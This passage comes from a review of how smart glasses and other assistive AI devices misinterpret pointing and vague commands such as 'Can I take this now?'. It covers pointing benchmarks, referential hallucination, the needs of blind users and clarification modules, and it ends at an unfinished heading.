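# Misunderstood Pointing and Vague Commands in Assistive AI Devices

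## Deictic instructions and how a wrong guess causes harm

A deictic instruction is a command or question whose meaning depends on the situation in which someone speaks it. Examples are "Read this one", "What's over there?" and "Take me to that door". The listener needs a pointing hand, a glance or a shared view to identify the referent, which is the object or place the speaker means. People talk this way to each other and now also to devices with cameras, such as smart glasses, phone apps that describe photographs for blind people, and robots that fetch things. If the device picks the wrong referent, a sighted user will often notice, but a blind user may have no way to tell.

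A command is underspecified when it omits something the assistant needs in order to act correctly. "Bring me a cup" contains no pointing word, but it doesn't specify which cup or whether to fill it. Many requests contain a pointing word and also leave out other necessary information. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (2026), which tests AI models on egocentric images (images from the user's own viewpoint), includes the example "How do I use this?" To answer, the assistant needs to know what "this" refers to and have some idea of what the user is trying to do.

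Suppose a blind woman has a headache and two boxes of tablets on the table, both from the same manufacturer and in the same size and colours. One contains a painkiller, and the other contains blood-pressure tablets, which she takes once a day and already took at breakfast. She picks up the blood-pressure tablets, holds the box in front of her smart glasses and asks, "Can I take this now?" The right answer is no, but to reach it the assistant has to establish which box she means, what is in it, when she last took one, and that she is asking about swallowing a tablet.

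### Why people say "this"

People say "this" instead of naming an object partly because it is shorter. In *GazePointAR*, Lee, Chu and colleagues (2024) asked twelve people to find a pasta recipe that used a particular jar of sauce. Participants used an average of 8.4 words with Google's voice assistant, which had no view of the jar, and 6.3 with the researchers' own headset assistant, which tracked where they looked. All of them said "this" to the headset assistant. The saving of about two words is small, and the participants' remarks suggest a better reason, which is that some of them did not know how to pronounce the brand name, Rao's. One participant, asked to find out about a person in a magazine, said that if you don't know who someone is, "who is she?" is the only question you can ask.

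That reason applies even more to someone who cannot read the label. But Lee and colleagues excluded anyone with a visual disability, and their participants made "this" clear by looking. Nobody pointed in the recipe task. *Vid2Coach* (2025), a prototype that turns how-to videos into live coaching, treats both gaze and pointing as less reliable cues for blind and low-vision people, meaning people with no sight or with sight loss that glasses do not correct. These users must rely mostly on the camera, holding the object up or facing it and hoping that it is in the frame. In trials of *Vid2Coach* with Meta glasses, the object was often outside the frame.

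### From the microphone to the answer

*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes commands to wearables as "often short and deictic" and notes that glasses without a screen cannot highlight the object they have selected, so they have to confirm it aloud. Shipments of glasses without a display grew by 210% from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in another survey, *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026).

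GazePointAR, the headset assistant from the recipe study, shows the processing chain clearly because its parts are still separate. The user says a wake phrase and then a question. Speech recognition turns the question into text, and the software searches the text for any of thirteen words such as "this", "there" or "her". If it finds one, it takes a photograph (about 2.3 seconds), sends it off to have objects, printed text and famous faces recognized (3.4 seconds), and works out which object lies under the user's gaze or pointing hand. It then replaces the pronoun with a description, so "How much is this?" becomes a question about a bottle with the words "Naked Mighty Mango 290 calories" on it. A language model answers that question (1.9 seconds) and a synthetic voice reads out the answer. The whole process took about seven and a half seconds.

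This design could fail the woman in the kitchen in two ways. The photograph comes after the question, so if she lowers the box as soon as she finishes speaking, she may get an answer about the table. The swap also happens before the language model receives the question, so if the software puts in the wrong box, the model gets a clear question about the wrong medicine, with no sign of any doubt about which box she meant.

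Newer assistants merge several of these steps. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) streams sound and video from the glasses to a server. One program there detects speech, another transcribes it, and a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images or video along with words and answers in words) processes the transcript and the video together. The model's output goes to a speech synthesiser or into a tool call, a structured request to another program such as a calendar or a nutrition database.

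A vision-language model on its own has no separate step for finding the referent. In *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026) write that a model must still find the word that depends on a gesture, work out from the hand what the user means, and connect that to an object before answering. They argue that most current models take in the whole image and sentence without any component that deals with hand position.

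### Four sources of error

Four separate faults could each lead the assistant to tell the woman yes.

Her words may be too vague. Even with a sharp photograph of the correct box, the assistant can't tell that she already took a tablet at breakfast. The label allows one a day, so the assistant could reasonably answer "yes, one tablet", which would be wrong for her. To learn about the earlier dose, it has to ask her or check a dosing record.

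Her thumb may cover half the name in the photograph, or the box may be tilted and blurred, and the model then fills in the name of the painkiller. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, a review of research on recognising medicines by camera, treats the task as difficult because many medicines look very similar and because lighting, angle and background all affect the result. Photographs by blind users add to the difficulty. Davis, Xie and Gurari (2019), in *Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users*, examined 265 pictures of medicine packages that people had sent to VizWiz, an app that put visual questions to remote workers. Only 46% of the pictures were legible, and only 6% contained complete information.

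In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested how such flaws affect four AI models, using 1,859 photographs of household products from VizWiz users. They kept only pictures in which a person could still identify the product. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of products correctly in clean pictures, 75% in pictures with flaws such as blur or bad framing, and 69% in pictures with several flaws. Newer models probably do better, but none can read a dosage covered by the user's thumb.

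The assistant may also misread the gesture and, with both boxes in view, answer about the painkiller on the table instead of the box in her hand. This is called referential hallucination, which means answering confidently about a nearby or eye-catching object instead of the one the user pointed at. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* traces the problem to training data that lacks spatial labels, without which models fail to separate how a hand looks from where it points. In tests by Choi and colleagues, even GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, identified the object correctly only 75.6% of the time. A box in the user's hand should be easier to identify than one she points to on a shelf, but a system built around gaze would lose that advantage with a user whose eyes do not rest on the box.

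The assistant can also identify the right box and read it correctly, but mistake what she wants to know. If she asks "Can I take this now?" and it assumes she means the expiry date, it may answer "Yes, it's good until March." The answer is true, but she hears permission to take it. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this mismatch in Be My AI, a phone app feature that describes photographs. The app described the whole picture before accepting a question, a limitation that six of the eleven blind participants found critical. In the participants' diaries, the median input was 10 words and the median response was 160, though most exchanges still got people what they needed.

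Yang and colleagues sorted the failures of their own glasses assistant and found that errors of perception and errors of intent were the most common, especially in poor light or when the wearer's head moved fast. Their intent category includes both misreading "this" and choosing the wrong tool. In the kitchen, it helps to separate a misread gesture from a misread goal, because the assistant needs to ask which box the woman means in the first case and what she wants to do with it in the second. She hears the same "yes" after either error, so she can't tell from the answer that anything went wrong.

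### When an error becomes harm

A wrong "yes" does damage only if she acts on it, cannot catch the mistake first, and cannot easily undo what she did. She cannot undo swallowing a tablet the way she can put a box back on the table.

The woman can't check the answer by glancing at the box, as a sighted user would, and touch is little help with two boxes of the same size. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind participants tried out a prototype recogniser on common food items and caught only half of its mistakes, possibly because the packages were so alike in shape and size. *Interventions to improve the safe and effective use of medicines*, a review of seven studies with visually impaired patients, describes other ways to identify medicines: braille labels, plastic ring clips that distinguish eye-drop bottles by touch, and ScripTalk, a system that identifies the medicine aloud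 when someone scans a chip in the label. With a braille label on the box, the same wrong answer would probably have delayed her by only a few seconds, so the harm depends on the other checks available to her as well as on the model.

In a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people by Garg and colleagues, more than 45% would rely on AI most or nearly all of the time to read a medicine label, and more than half rarely or never ask a sighted person to verify what the AI tells them about a product. Yet 53.5% leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. Privacy may partly explain the tension between these answers, since more than half also preferred AI where personal privacy mattered most.

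It is hard to say how often errors lead to harm, because the evidence is of different kinds. Benchmarks count wrong answers about recorded clips and photographs, but nobody acts on those answers, so a 25% error rate on test photographs does not mean a 25% chance of harm. Surveys and diaries add near misses that people remember, which are not documented injuries. For example, one respondent, whose husband is allergic to peaches, had an app that mistook tinned pears for peaches.

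The stakes of a command are the amount of harm that follows if the assistant acts on the wrong interpretation. They depend on the object (the same question about an umbrella would hardly matter) and on the kind of help. So far the assistant has only given the woman information, which leaves a pause before she acts. When an assistant guides someone's movement, that pause almost disappears because the person turns each instruction straight into a step. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sent images to a cloud service and took 570 to 650 milliseconds to reply. A walking person covers about half a metre in that time, so even a correct answer can be out of date when it arrives. The paper also describes a small study in which Meta AI on Ray-Ban glasses sent a participant to search the wrong side of a room, where the reported harm was roughly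 four minutes of lost time.

Users ask assistive AI for guidance as well as information. Be My AI's terms of service exclude its use as a mobility aid, yet nearly 10% of the diary exchanges that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues collected contained questions about where an object was or which way it faced.

A robot that acts physically can remove the pause, fetching the wrong box and tipping out a tablet before the woman hears a word. Tool calls can cause similar harm, because a wrong entry in a medication log will spoil every later answer about when the next dose is due. Yang and colleagues limited their glasses to tools that could not destroy data or control machinery, and their design requires the user's explicit confirmation for commands with side effects, such as a calendar edit. They tested the system on low-risk tasks with healthy adults, so it is unclear whether those precautions would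 suffice for a blind user with a medicine box.

### What the assistant can do

An assistant that receives "Can I take this now?" has five possible responses:

- It can act, which means answering the question or carrying out the command on its best interpretation.
- It can ask a clarifying question, such as "Do you mean the box in your hand?", and wait for the reply.
- It can decline to answer, also known as abstention, because the evidence does not suffice, for instance when the name of the medicine is out of frame.
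- It can refuse a command whose meaning is clear enough, because carrying it out would be dangerous.
- It can hand over, passing the task to a human helper.

Asking a question or declining to answer can also be the wrong choice. A question takes the user's time, which the assistant built by Yang and colleagues weighs against what the reply would add. When participants in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues asked for advice about medicines, Be My AI referred them to professionals, which the researchers considered appropriate. For the woman with the headache, that would be sound advice about the dose, but it would leave her believing that the box contains painkillers.

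## How often models pick the wrong object when a user points

To answer a question like "Can I take this now?", an assistant must first work out what "this" is. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* presents EgoPoint-Bench, a test of how well vision-language models do this when the user points with a finger. People answered 95.9% of the questions correctly. The best ready-made model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 62.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant scored 59.3%. Random guessing would score 30.2%, so the models do use some information from the picture, but they still get more than a third of the questions wrong.

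### How EgoPoint-Bench works

EgoPoint-Bench has 11,729 questions about pictures from the wearer's viewpoint, each showing a hand pointing at something. Of these questions, 10,567 use computer-generated pictures and 1,162 use real ones.

To make a simulated picture, the researchers' software chooses a target in one of 1,838 virtual scenes and places a virtual person within about three metres of it. It turns the person's camera, which has a wide view like that of smart glasses, towards the target and adds one of 42 model hands at the bottom of the picture. Then it rotates the hand until the index finger lines up with the target. If u is the finger's initial direction and v is the direction from the hand to the target (both vectors of length 1), the hand turns through the angle θ = arccos(u · v). To make sure the correct object is clear, the software traces a straight line from the fingertip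 to the target and discards the picture if the line hits something else on the way.

For the real pictures, eight volunteers wore smart glasses in places such as furniture shops, supermarkets, flats, streets and zoos. When something interested them, they pointed at it, said its name and asked a question or described it. Software picked the sharpest frames from each recording, and annotators kept those that clearly showed the hand and confirmed with the volunteers which object they had meant. This process makes the answers reliable but removes most of the blurred and badly framed pictures that a blind user's assistant would have to handle.

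Gemini 3 Pro then wrote the questions from pictures in which a red box marked the target. The researchers told it to include tempting wrong options, such as another object in the same scene or one of a similar colour. They checked the simulated test questions by hand and corrected errors in 3% of them.

The questions test five skills: identifying an object or its colour, saying what it is for, locating it relative to other things, reading text on it, and rejecting false suggestions, such as "Is this item a dartboard?" They are worded at three levels. The first mentions the gesture ("the object I am pointing at"), the second only hints at a place ("that thing over there"), and the third uses only a pronoun such as "this".

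### Simulated and real pictures

The overall scores hide a large difference between the two kinds of picture.

| | Simulated | Real | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.2% | 71.8% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 72.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 54.8% | 66.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3% | 58.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 81.4% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
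| Guessing | 31.1% | 28.9% | 30.2% |

Fine-tuning (further training for a specific task) on simulated pictures alone raised the score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, from 58.2% to 77.8%. Nearly all of its 15-point lead over Gemini 3 Flash comes from simulated pictures, which resemble the ones it had just trained on. With real pictures, the fine-tuned model only matched Gemini 3 Pro, which had no extra training. It was better at rejecting false suggestions, but worse at basic recognition (60.4% against 66.6%) and at reading text (71.9% against 83.3%). Reading text is probably the skill that matters most for a woman with two similar boxes of tablets.

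Most of the questions are also easier than real ones, because they offer four options or ask for true or false. On basic recognition, Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.4% on multiple-choice questions but 33.9% when it had to answer in its own words. GPT-4o graded the open answers and could give partial credit, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But people wearing smart glasses don't usually give the device a list of answers to choose from, so the lower figure may be closer to everyday use.

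The newest commercial models in the table are about a year old. Their successors are probably better, but the project page for *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* gives no scores for them.

### What the models pick instead

The researchers manually reviewed 400 wrong answers from Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 3 Pro to find the causes. Sometimes the model identified the right object but reasoned incorrectly about it. More often, the error was a referential hallucination, which arose in one of two ways.

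One way models pick the wrong object is by choosing whatever is next to the finger. In one real picture, a user points at a white jacket with a brown one nearby. From the camera's position, the finger looks closer to the brown jacket, and both models answered that the jacket was brown. A model has to follow the finger's direction in three dimensions, which a flat picture shows poorly. Another way is by ignoring the hand and describing something prominent elsewhere in the scene.

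A referential hallucination often correctly describes a real object in the room, so it is harder to catch by common sense than an ordinary hallucination, which describes something that doesn't exist. A blind man who knows he owns a white jacket and a brown one will find nothing odd in the answer "brown", even if he is pointing at the white one. In another example, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the brand of a drink as Oatly when the user was pointing at Vitasoy. That answer is believable, but the mistake matters to anyone who avoids soya.

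Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B corrected between 57% and 72% of these failures, depending on the type of error and the kind of picture.

### Does it help to speak more precisely?

The scores give little reason to advise users to say "the object I am pointing at" instead of "this". With real pictures, Gemini 3 Pro got 72.6% on questions that mentioned the gesture and 72.8% on questions with only a pronoun. It did worst on questions with the vague "that thing over there", at 65.2%. With simulated pictures, it scored lower when the question mentioned the gesture (51.0%) than when it used only a pronoun (59.5%). A larger Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-32B, showed the same pattern with simulated pictures, but GPT-5 mini did slightly better when the question mentioned the gesture.

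The questions at the three levels are about different objects, so some of these gaps may be accidental. But a model that could follow a pointing finger should do better when told to look at it, and on the whole these models didn't. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 81% to 84% at all three levels on simulated pictures.

### Questions about things that are not there

People make false assumptions about what is in front of them, and those who can't see the object presumably make more. EgoPoint-Bench includes questions about absent objects and parts, such as whether a package contains a fork when it doesn't. On real pictures, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 71.3% on these questions and Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.0%, compared with 89.1% for people and 45.8% for guessing. On simulated pictures, GPT-5.2 Instant did no better than chance, and GPT-5 mini did clearly worse, at 36.1%.

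Fine-tuning appears to fix this almost completely. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 53.2% to 88.6% on the real pictures. But one result makes it hard to fully accept the paper's view that such gains are a sign the models have learned to use the pointing hand. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much older model, reached 95.4% after fine-tuning, higher than people scored. The same model scored only 37.5% on basic recognition in real pictures. A model that often can't identify what the user is pointing at shouldn't be able to rule out wrong objects so reliably. It may simply have learned that the right answer to a suspicious question is usually no.

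That habit of reflexively answering "no" would protect the woman with the tablets if she asked "Is this the painkiller?" while holding the wrong box, but it could hurt her if she asked "Is this the one with nuts in it?"

### Giving the model the position of the hand

Choi and colleagues built a dataset called EgoPointVQA, though they think models need more than extra training examples. It has 4,000 synthetic videos and 400 real ones, which 20 people recorded while wearing Meta Ray-Ban glasses. The test set has 672 multiple-choice questions about 300 of the real videos. The questions ask what an object is, what it is used for, what features it has, where it is, how many like it are in view, or in what order the user pointed at several objects.

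GPT-5 scored 75.6% on plain identification, but it averaged 62.6% across all six kinds of question and scored 53.6% when the user pointed at several objects in turn. Five people who took the same test averaged 95.9%.

The researchers' remedy is the Hand Intent Token. A vision-language model converts each video frame into tokens, which are lists of numbers that it processes in one sequence together with the words of the question. Choi and colleagues add one more token per frame to describe the hand. An existing program, WiLoR, estimates the position of 21 points on the hand in three dimensions, which gives 63 numbers. A small network then turns those numbers into a token:

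H = W₂ σ(W₁ LN(k))

Here k is the list of 63 numbers, and LN rescales them to a standard range. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights the network learns in training, and σ is a fixed curve that lets it learn more than simple proportions. The result has the same length as the model's other tokens, so it can go into the sequence next to its frame. If WiLoR's confidence that a frame contains a hand is below 50%, the frame gets no hand token.

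With the open model InternVL3-8B, training on the new videos alone raised identification accuracy from 66.1% to 68.5%. Adding the hand tokens raised it to 75.0% and added about a quarter of a second of computing time. Supplying the same information by drawing on the video worked less well. An arrow from the fingertip gave 70.2%, and the 21 points gave 57.1%, below the original 66.1%.

EgoPoint-Bench partly supports this view. Fine-tuning raised the overall score of InternVL3.5-8B, a close relative, by 26 points on simulated pictures, but its basic recognition in real pictures rose only from 50.1% to 50.6%. Qwen3-VL-8B gained more than 12 points on the same measure, so it seems that some models can learn to follow a finger from examples and others can't. Hand tokens also have only a small advantage over choosing a better model. The best version with hand tokens averaged 68.1% across the six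 kinds of question, while Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 67.5% without tokens or extra training.

When the hand was removed from the videos, the model with hand tokens identified the correct object 41.7% of the time, down from 75.0%. That is still twice the rate expected from guessing. People tend to face the thing they are asking about, which puts it near the middle of the picture, so a model can do fairly well by choosing the object there. This works much less well for someone who can't aim the camera by sight.

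### Drawing a box around the target

A multiple-choice answer can be right by luck. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language*, tested the choice of object more directly by having models draw a box around it. Their dataset, EgoPoint-Ground, has 15,338 pictures, about two fifths of them real and the rest synthetic or AI-edited. The dataset is deliberately difficult, with at least two objects of the same kind in nearly two thirds of the pictures and a partly hidden target in 42.5%.

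A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. On real pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B got 70.1% right and people got 91.8%. When models also had to answer a question about the object, the best one scored 54.4% and people scored 87.7%.

Li and colleagues also varied what they told the models. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B found the target 56.6% of the time when given only the picture, with the hand visible. Adding a phrase such as "this boy" raised that to 68.4%. Adding the position of the hand as well raised it only to 70.2%, which suggests that models can find the hand but have trouble working out where it points. The effect of the phrase is the more useful finding for users, who may get better results by saying "this bottle" instead of "this" if they know by touch that the object is a bottle.

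The researchers' own method, SV-CoT, has the model estimate the direction of the hand, extend a line from it, keep only the objects that the line crosses, and then pick the one that best fits the user's words. This raised the score on real pictures from 70.1% to 81.8%. If nothing on the line fits well enough, the method returns no object. An assistant needs that option because a user may well point at an empty shelf. About 14% of the pictures in EgoPoint-Ground are negative samples, where the method should return no object, but the main results include no separate score for them, so it is unclear how often SV-CoT does so.

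### GazePointAR and the habit of looking

Systems have combined speech with gestures since at least "Put That There" in 1980. GazePointAR combined both with eye tracking. Lee and colleagues tested it with twelve participants, who did a recipe task, then checked a sum on paper, compared the prices of two items and identified a person in a magazine. The participants then made up 32 questions of their own, and GazePointAR answered 13 of them satisfactorily.

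The researchers then built a second version, which left "this" in the question and told the language model separately what the user was looking at. The lead author wore it for four hours a day over five days, in places including cafés, shops and a gym, and got satisfactory answers to 20 of 48 questions.

These success rates of about 41% measure something different from the benchmark scores, which look better. The assistant failed many questions because it lacked information, such as the prices in a particular shop, or because its object recogniser had no category for gym equipment or dog breeds. It failed others because it captured the user's gaze only once, just after the question, and a question like "Which is healthier, this or that?" needs at least two glances. It also kept no record of what it had seen, so it couldn't answer "Did I take this vitamin today?", which is close to what the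 woman with the tablets needs to know.

Users could also often tell when GazePointAR had failed. When one asked how to use a gym machine, it replied that it had no information about the equipment and requested more details. A modern vision-language model that mistakes the machine for the one beside it will instead give fluent instructions for the wrong one. One participant in the laboratory was unsure whether GazePointAR had identified both items in the price comparison and said, "I really want to know what it thought I meant."

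The participants used their gaze for all 32 of their own questions and pointed for only six, always at things far away. The lead author never pointed during the five days, partly because it felt awkward in public. So a pointing test covers the less common case for sighted people with eye tracking. For blind people, what they do with their hands matters more than their gaze.

### Who the tests leave out

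None of the papers on the three pointing datasets mentions recruiting blind people or people with a tremor or limited arm movement. Choi and colleagues recruited participants aged 18 to 45 and told them to hold out an index finger for at least two seconds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset covers only standard index-finger pointing in still pictures. In the simulated part of EgoPoint-Bench, the software lines up every finger with its target.

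Even sighted people don't always point with just an index finger. Flack, Naylor and Leavens (2018), in *Pointing to Visible and Invisible Targets*, asked 605 passers-by for directions to local landmarks. Most used an index finger when the landmark was in plain view. When it was out of sight, they often pointed a second time, using the whole hand. A blind person pointing at a shelf she remembers may do something similar, although the study doesn't show that.

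Blind people do point. In *Lack of Visual Experience Affects Multimodal Language Production*, people blind from birth made more pointing gestures towards landmarks than sighted people did when describing movements, though the difference between the groups as a whole was only marginally significant. *Visuospatial experience shapes the form of gestures* reports that blind speakers' hands traced the path of a movement more precisely than sighted speakers' hands did. Both studies are about gestures that accompany a description, so they don't show how accurately a blind person points at one carton on a shelf.

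Blind people have a better method for objects within reach, which is to touch them. In *Hand-Priming in Object Localization for Assistive Egocentric Vision*, Lee, Shrivastava and Kacorri (2020) note that many blind people hold the object they want to identify, or place a hand beside it to help aim the camera. Their program first finds the outline of the hand and then uses it to find the object. It produced fewer false detections than the other methods they tried. They were especially concerned about false detections because earlier work had found that blind users trusted such feedback even when they knew it could be wrong. However, only one blind person contributed test data.

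*TouchScribe* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in building an assistant around these habits. The user wears a phone on a neck mount. The system describes an object when the user holds it, gives the colour at a spot when they point there with the other hand, and reads out the text when they swipe up with two fingers. If the user holds one object in each hand, the system compares them and says which is in the left hand and which is in the right. That would suit the woman with the tablets well, since she could feel which box each description belonged to.

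Eight blind and low-vision people tried the system on cups, spice bottles, sprays and snacks, and completed 27 of 32 tasks. Two participants failed to sort four similar spray bottles after the system misread or invented text on the curved surfaces. Gesture recognition had an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 means no missed or false gestures. Some false detections came from idle hand movements, which interrupted and restarted the description. A few participants learned to move their hands out of view to make it pause. Keeping their hands in view also took effort, even though participants were seated and the researchers had adjusted the camera and lighting for each person.

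The benchmark scores could be too low or too high for blind users. A 60% score for distant pointing is probably too low for an object in the user's hand, but the benchmarks also use clear pictures by people who could see what they were aiming at. The closest thing to a direct check comes from Choi and colleagues, who also ran their model on EgoBlind, a test of visual assistance for blind people. InternVL3-8B improved from 52.8% to 57.5% with their training and hand tokens. The gain is encouraging, but it could have come from the tokens or the extra first-person video, and 57.5% is still a poor score.

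The scores are even less informative for people with a tremor or limited arm movement, and geometry suggests they could have serious difficulty. Pointing five degrees off misses a target two metres away by about 17 centimetres, which is more than the width of most medicine boxes. Blur from a shaking hand also makes the 21 points less reliable, and Choi and colleagues list motion blur among the remaining causes of failure. When they raised the confidence required to recognise a hand from 50% to 70%, identification fell from 75.0% to 64.9% because the stricter setting threw out valid gestures. A user whose hand is hard to recognise could lose the benefit of the tokens in the same way.

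Some users can't keep a finger still for two seconds, so telling them to do so won't solve the problem. If such a user can reach the object, the assistant could let her touch it instead of pointing. If she can't, it could name the two or three things she might be pointing at and let her choose.

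## Clarifying questions in Egocentric Co-Pilot

One kind of clarifying question lets the user choose between two or three possible objects. Yang and colleagues designed Egocentric Co-Pilot, their smart-glasses assistant, to ask questions when it is unsure. They suggest that developers could turn this feature on only for sensitive uses such as navigation aids, which would be a form of selective clarification (asking only in some settings or cases). The idea is sensible, but nobody has measured whether it helps, and the part of the system that works out what a user is pointing at never asks questions.

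The feature comes from the same group's earlier paper, *Plug-and-Play Clarifier* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an add-on that developers can attach to an existing model without retraining it. One module asks about vague wording, another tells the user how to improve a bad picture, and a third follows a pointing finger. In the main example, someone points at a toy and asks, "Is this a good gift?" A standard model assumes that the gift is for a small child and recommends the toy, but the gift is a birthday present for a university student. The add-on tells the user to move the camera up and asks who the gift is for, what the occasion is and how much the user can spend.

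### Asking for the most important missing detail

To deal with vague wording, a language model reads the request and the conversation so far and makes two lists, one of the details it knows and one of the details it lacks:

(K, M) = Analyze(U₀, H)

Here U₀ is the original request, H is the conversation so far, K is the list of known details and M is the list of missing ones. The model gives each missing detail a priority, such as "critical" or "important", and asks about the one with the highest priority. It then adds the question and reply to H and rebuilds K and M. When no high-priority detail is missing, the model stops asking and summarizes what the user wants.

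The woman with the two boxes of tablets might ask, "Can I take this now?" The list of missing details should include the time of her last dose. If the model ranks that detail as critical, the assistant will ask her about it and, if she says she took a tablet at breakfast, tell her no. But the model does the ranking itself, so if it ranks the last dose as unimportant, the loop will end without that question.

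Yang and colleagues tested the loop with simulated users on IN3, a collection of vague text requests. With GPT-4, the loop recovered 80.5% of the important missing details, up from 75.4% without it, but the average conversation doubled from 1.85 rounds to 3.71. Mistral-7B-v0.3, a much smaller model, recovered nothing without the loop and 74.8% with it, but it needed an average of 12 rounds, more than most people would accept when asking about a box of tablets.

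A second test measured only whether the models could tell that a request was vague. It used *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 12,134 text questions, each labeled ambiguous or clear. The loop raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 24.4% to 53.0%. That is close to the score of about 52% that a program would get on the full benchmark by calling every question clear, since 6,352 of the questions are clear.

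The starting score of 24.4% is also strange, because random guessing would get about 50%. The model may have given many answers in the wrong format, a problem that Yang and colleagues report for another small model on IN3. If so, much of the improvement comes from producing usable answers, not from getting better at recognizing what is vague. The larger Qwen2.5-72B's improvement from 54.2% to 65.4% is more convincing.

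CLAMBER has no pictures or gestures. Its closest equivalent to an unclear "this" is a set of questions with an unexplained pronoun, such as "When did he land on the moon?" The models Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 scored about 50% on these questions with two worked examples in the prompt. Those models are now very old, but even a good score on the rest of the benchmark would be weak evidence that an assistant notices when "this" could mean either of two boxes.

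### Telling the user to move the camera

The image check first picks out the object word in the request, such as "menu". An object detector then looks for a menu in the picture and draws a box around it. If it finds none, the glasses tell the user to point the camera at the menu. If it finds one, the software checks that the menu is not too small, too large, or cut off by the edge of the picture.

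It also calculates a score for sharpness:

S = w₁ · Norm(C₁) + w₂ · Norm(C₂)

C₁ measures how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring points, and it drops when the picture is out of focus. C₂ measures how much of the picture is fine detail, and it drops when the camera moves. Norm puts both on the same scale, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each one counts. If the score is too low or the framing is poor, the glasses give an instruction such as "Move further away" or "Hold steady" and then check the next picture.

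This is the most promising module for blind users, who can't see for themselves that the label is out of frame. Participants in the diary study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues already did something similar by hand, sending more photographs to get answers to some questions that would otherwise have been unanswerable. The check takes only about a fifth of a second on a powerful desktop graphics card.

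To test it, Yang and colleagues created VRA-Ego, a set of 1,000 samples captured with smart glasses. Half are pictures with deliberate flaws, and the model must say how to fix each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the right advice for 46.2% of the pictures on its own and 64.6% with the module. If partly correct advice counts, such as "left" instead of "top left", the figure with the module rises to 75.8%. A blind user who follows wrong advice may move the object further out of view, but the next check should catch that, so the usual result is probably wasted time rather than harm.

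The advice also has to be something the user can do. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give "Hold steady and refocus" as a sample instruction for a blurred whiteboard. But according to the appendix to the previous year's version, most AI glasses on the market have fixed-focus lenses, which users can't refocus. A blind woman holding a box too close to such a lens needs to be told to move the box away from her face.

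A sharp, well-framed picture can still show the wrong object. "Can I take this now?" doesn't name an object, so the model has to supply a name, and "medicine box" would fit both boxes on the table. A picture of the painkiller would pass every check even if the woman was asking about the blood-pressure tablets.

### Following the finger

The pointing module is supposed to prevent that mistake. It works from a single picture:

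1. The software outlines the hand and estimates the distance from the camera to everything in view. The result is a depth map, which gives a distance for each point in the picture.
2. It finds the tip and the base of the pointing finger and uses the depth map to place both in three dimensions.
3. It draws a line, or ray, from the base through the tip and onwards into the scene.
4. It looks for the place where the ray meets a surface.
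5. It cuts out the part of the picture that contains both this place and the hand, and passes that crop to a vision-language model along with the user's question.

The direction of the ray is:

v = (tip − base) / ‖tip − base‖

The division gives v a length of 1, so that it describes only a direction. To find where the ray meets a surface, the software compares two distances at each point p along it. One is the distance from the camera to p, and the other is the distance that the depth map gives for the same spot in the picture. While the ray is in mid-air, the depth map shows something further away behind it. Where the ray reaches an object, the two distances agree, so the software chooses the point with the smallest difference:

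P = arg min |depth(p) − D(p)|

D(p) is the distance from the depth map. The difference must also be below a fixed limit for the point to count.

The crop needs to include the hand because the model otherwise loses the link between the gesture and the object. Cropping also removes distractions from the rest of the room. When Yang and colleagues instead gave the model the whole picture with the target marked, its score fell by about 4%.

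This module is part of a "clarifier", but it doesn't ask the user to clarify anything. If the ray meets a surface, the software crops the picture and the model answers. The software crops without asking, whether the ray hits the middle of a medicine box or passes between two boxes. In their review of related work, Yang and colleagues give an imprecise pointing gesture as an example of something their system would detect and help the user correct, but none of the steps they describe does this. The assistant could use the geometry to ask which object the user meant when a second object lay almost as close to the ray as the first.

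The other half of VRA-Ego tests this module. People pointed with either hand at targets between 20 centimetres and 10 metres away, and an AI judge compared each answer with the correct one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4% on its own and 72.6% with the module, while GPT-4o rose from 65.2% to 69.0%. For Gemini, that is 26 more correct answers out of 500, with 137 still wrong.

In the Gemini test, the software recognised the pointing gesture in 95.2% of samples. Most of the failures must therefore have come later, when it followed the ray or when the model interpreted the crop. The module has no way to respond to those failures with a question, so a blind user would hear an answer instead.

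Yang and colleagues report thin or reflective surfaces as the main cause of failure. The distance to such objects is hard to estimate from a single picture, so the depth map may show the wall behind a glass bottle instead of the bottle. The ray then passes through the bottle, and the crop centres on what is behind it. Many things a blind person might want to identify at home are thin or shiny, including foil packs of tablets, jars, tins and cutlery.

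Following the ray takes less than 0.4 seconds on the researchers' graphics card, and the model then takes 5.7 seconds to answer. Newer models are probably faster, but checking for a second object near the ray would still add very little to the wait. A spoken question would add another exchange with the user.

### How Egocentric Co-Pilot decides whether to ask

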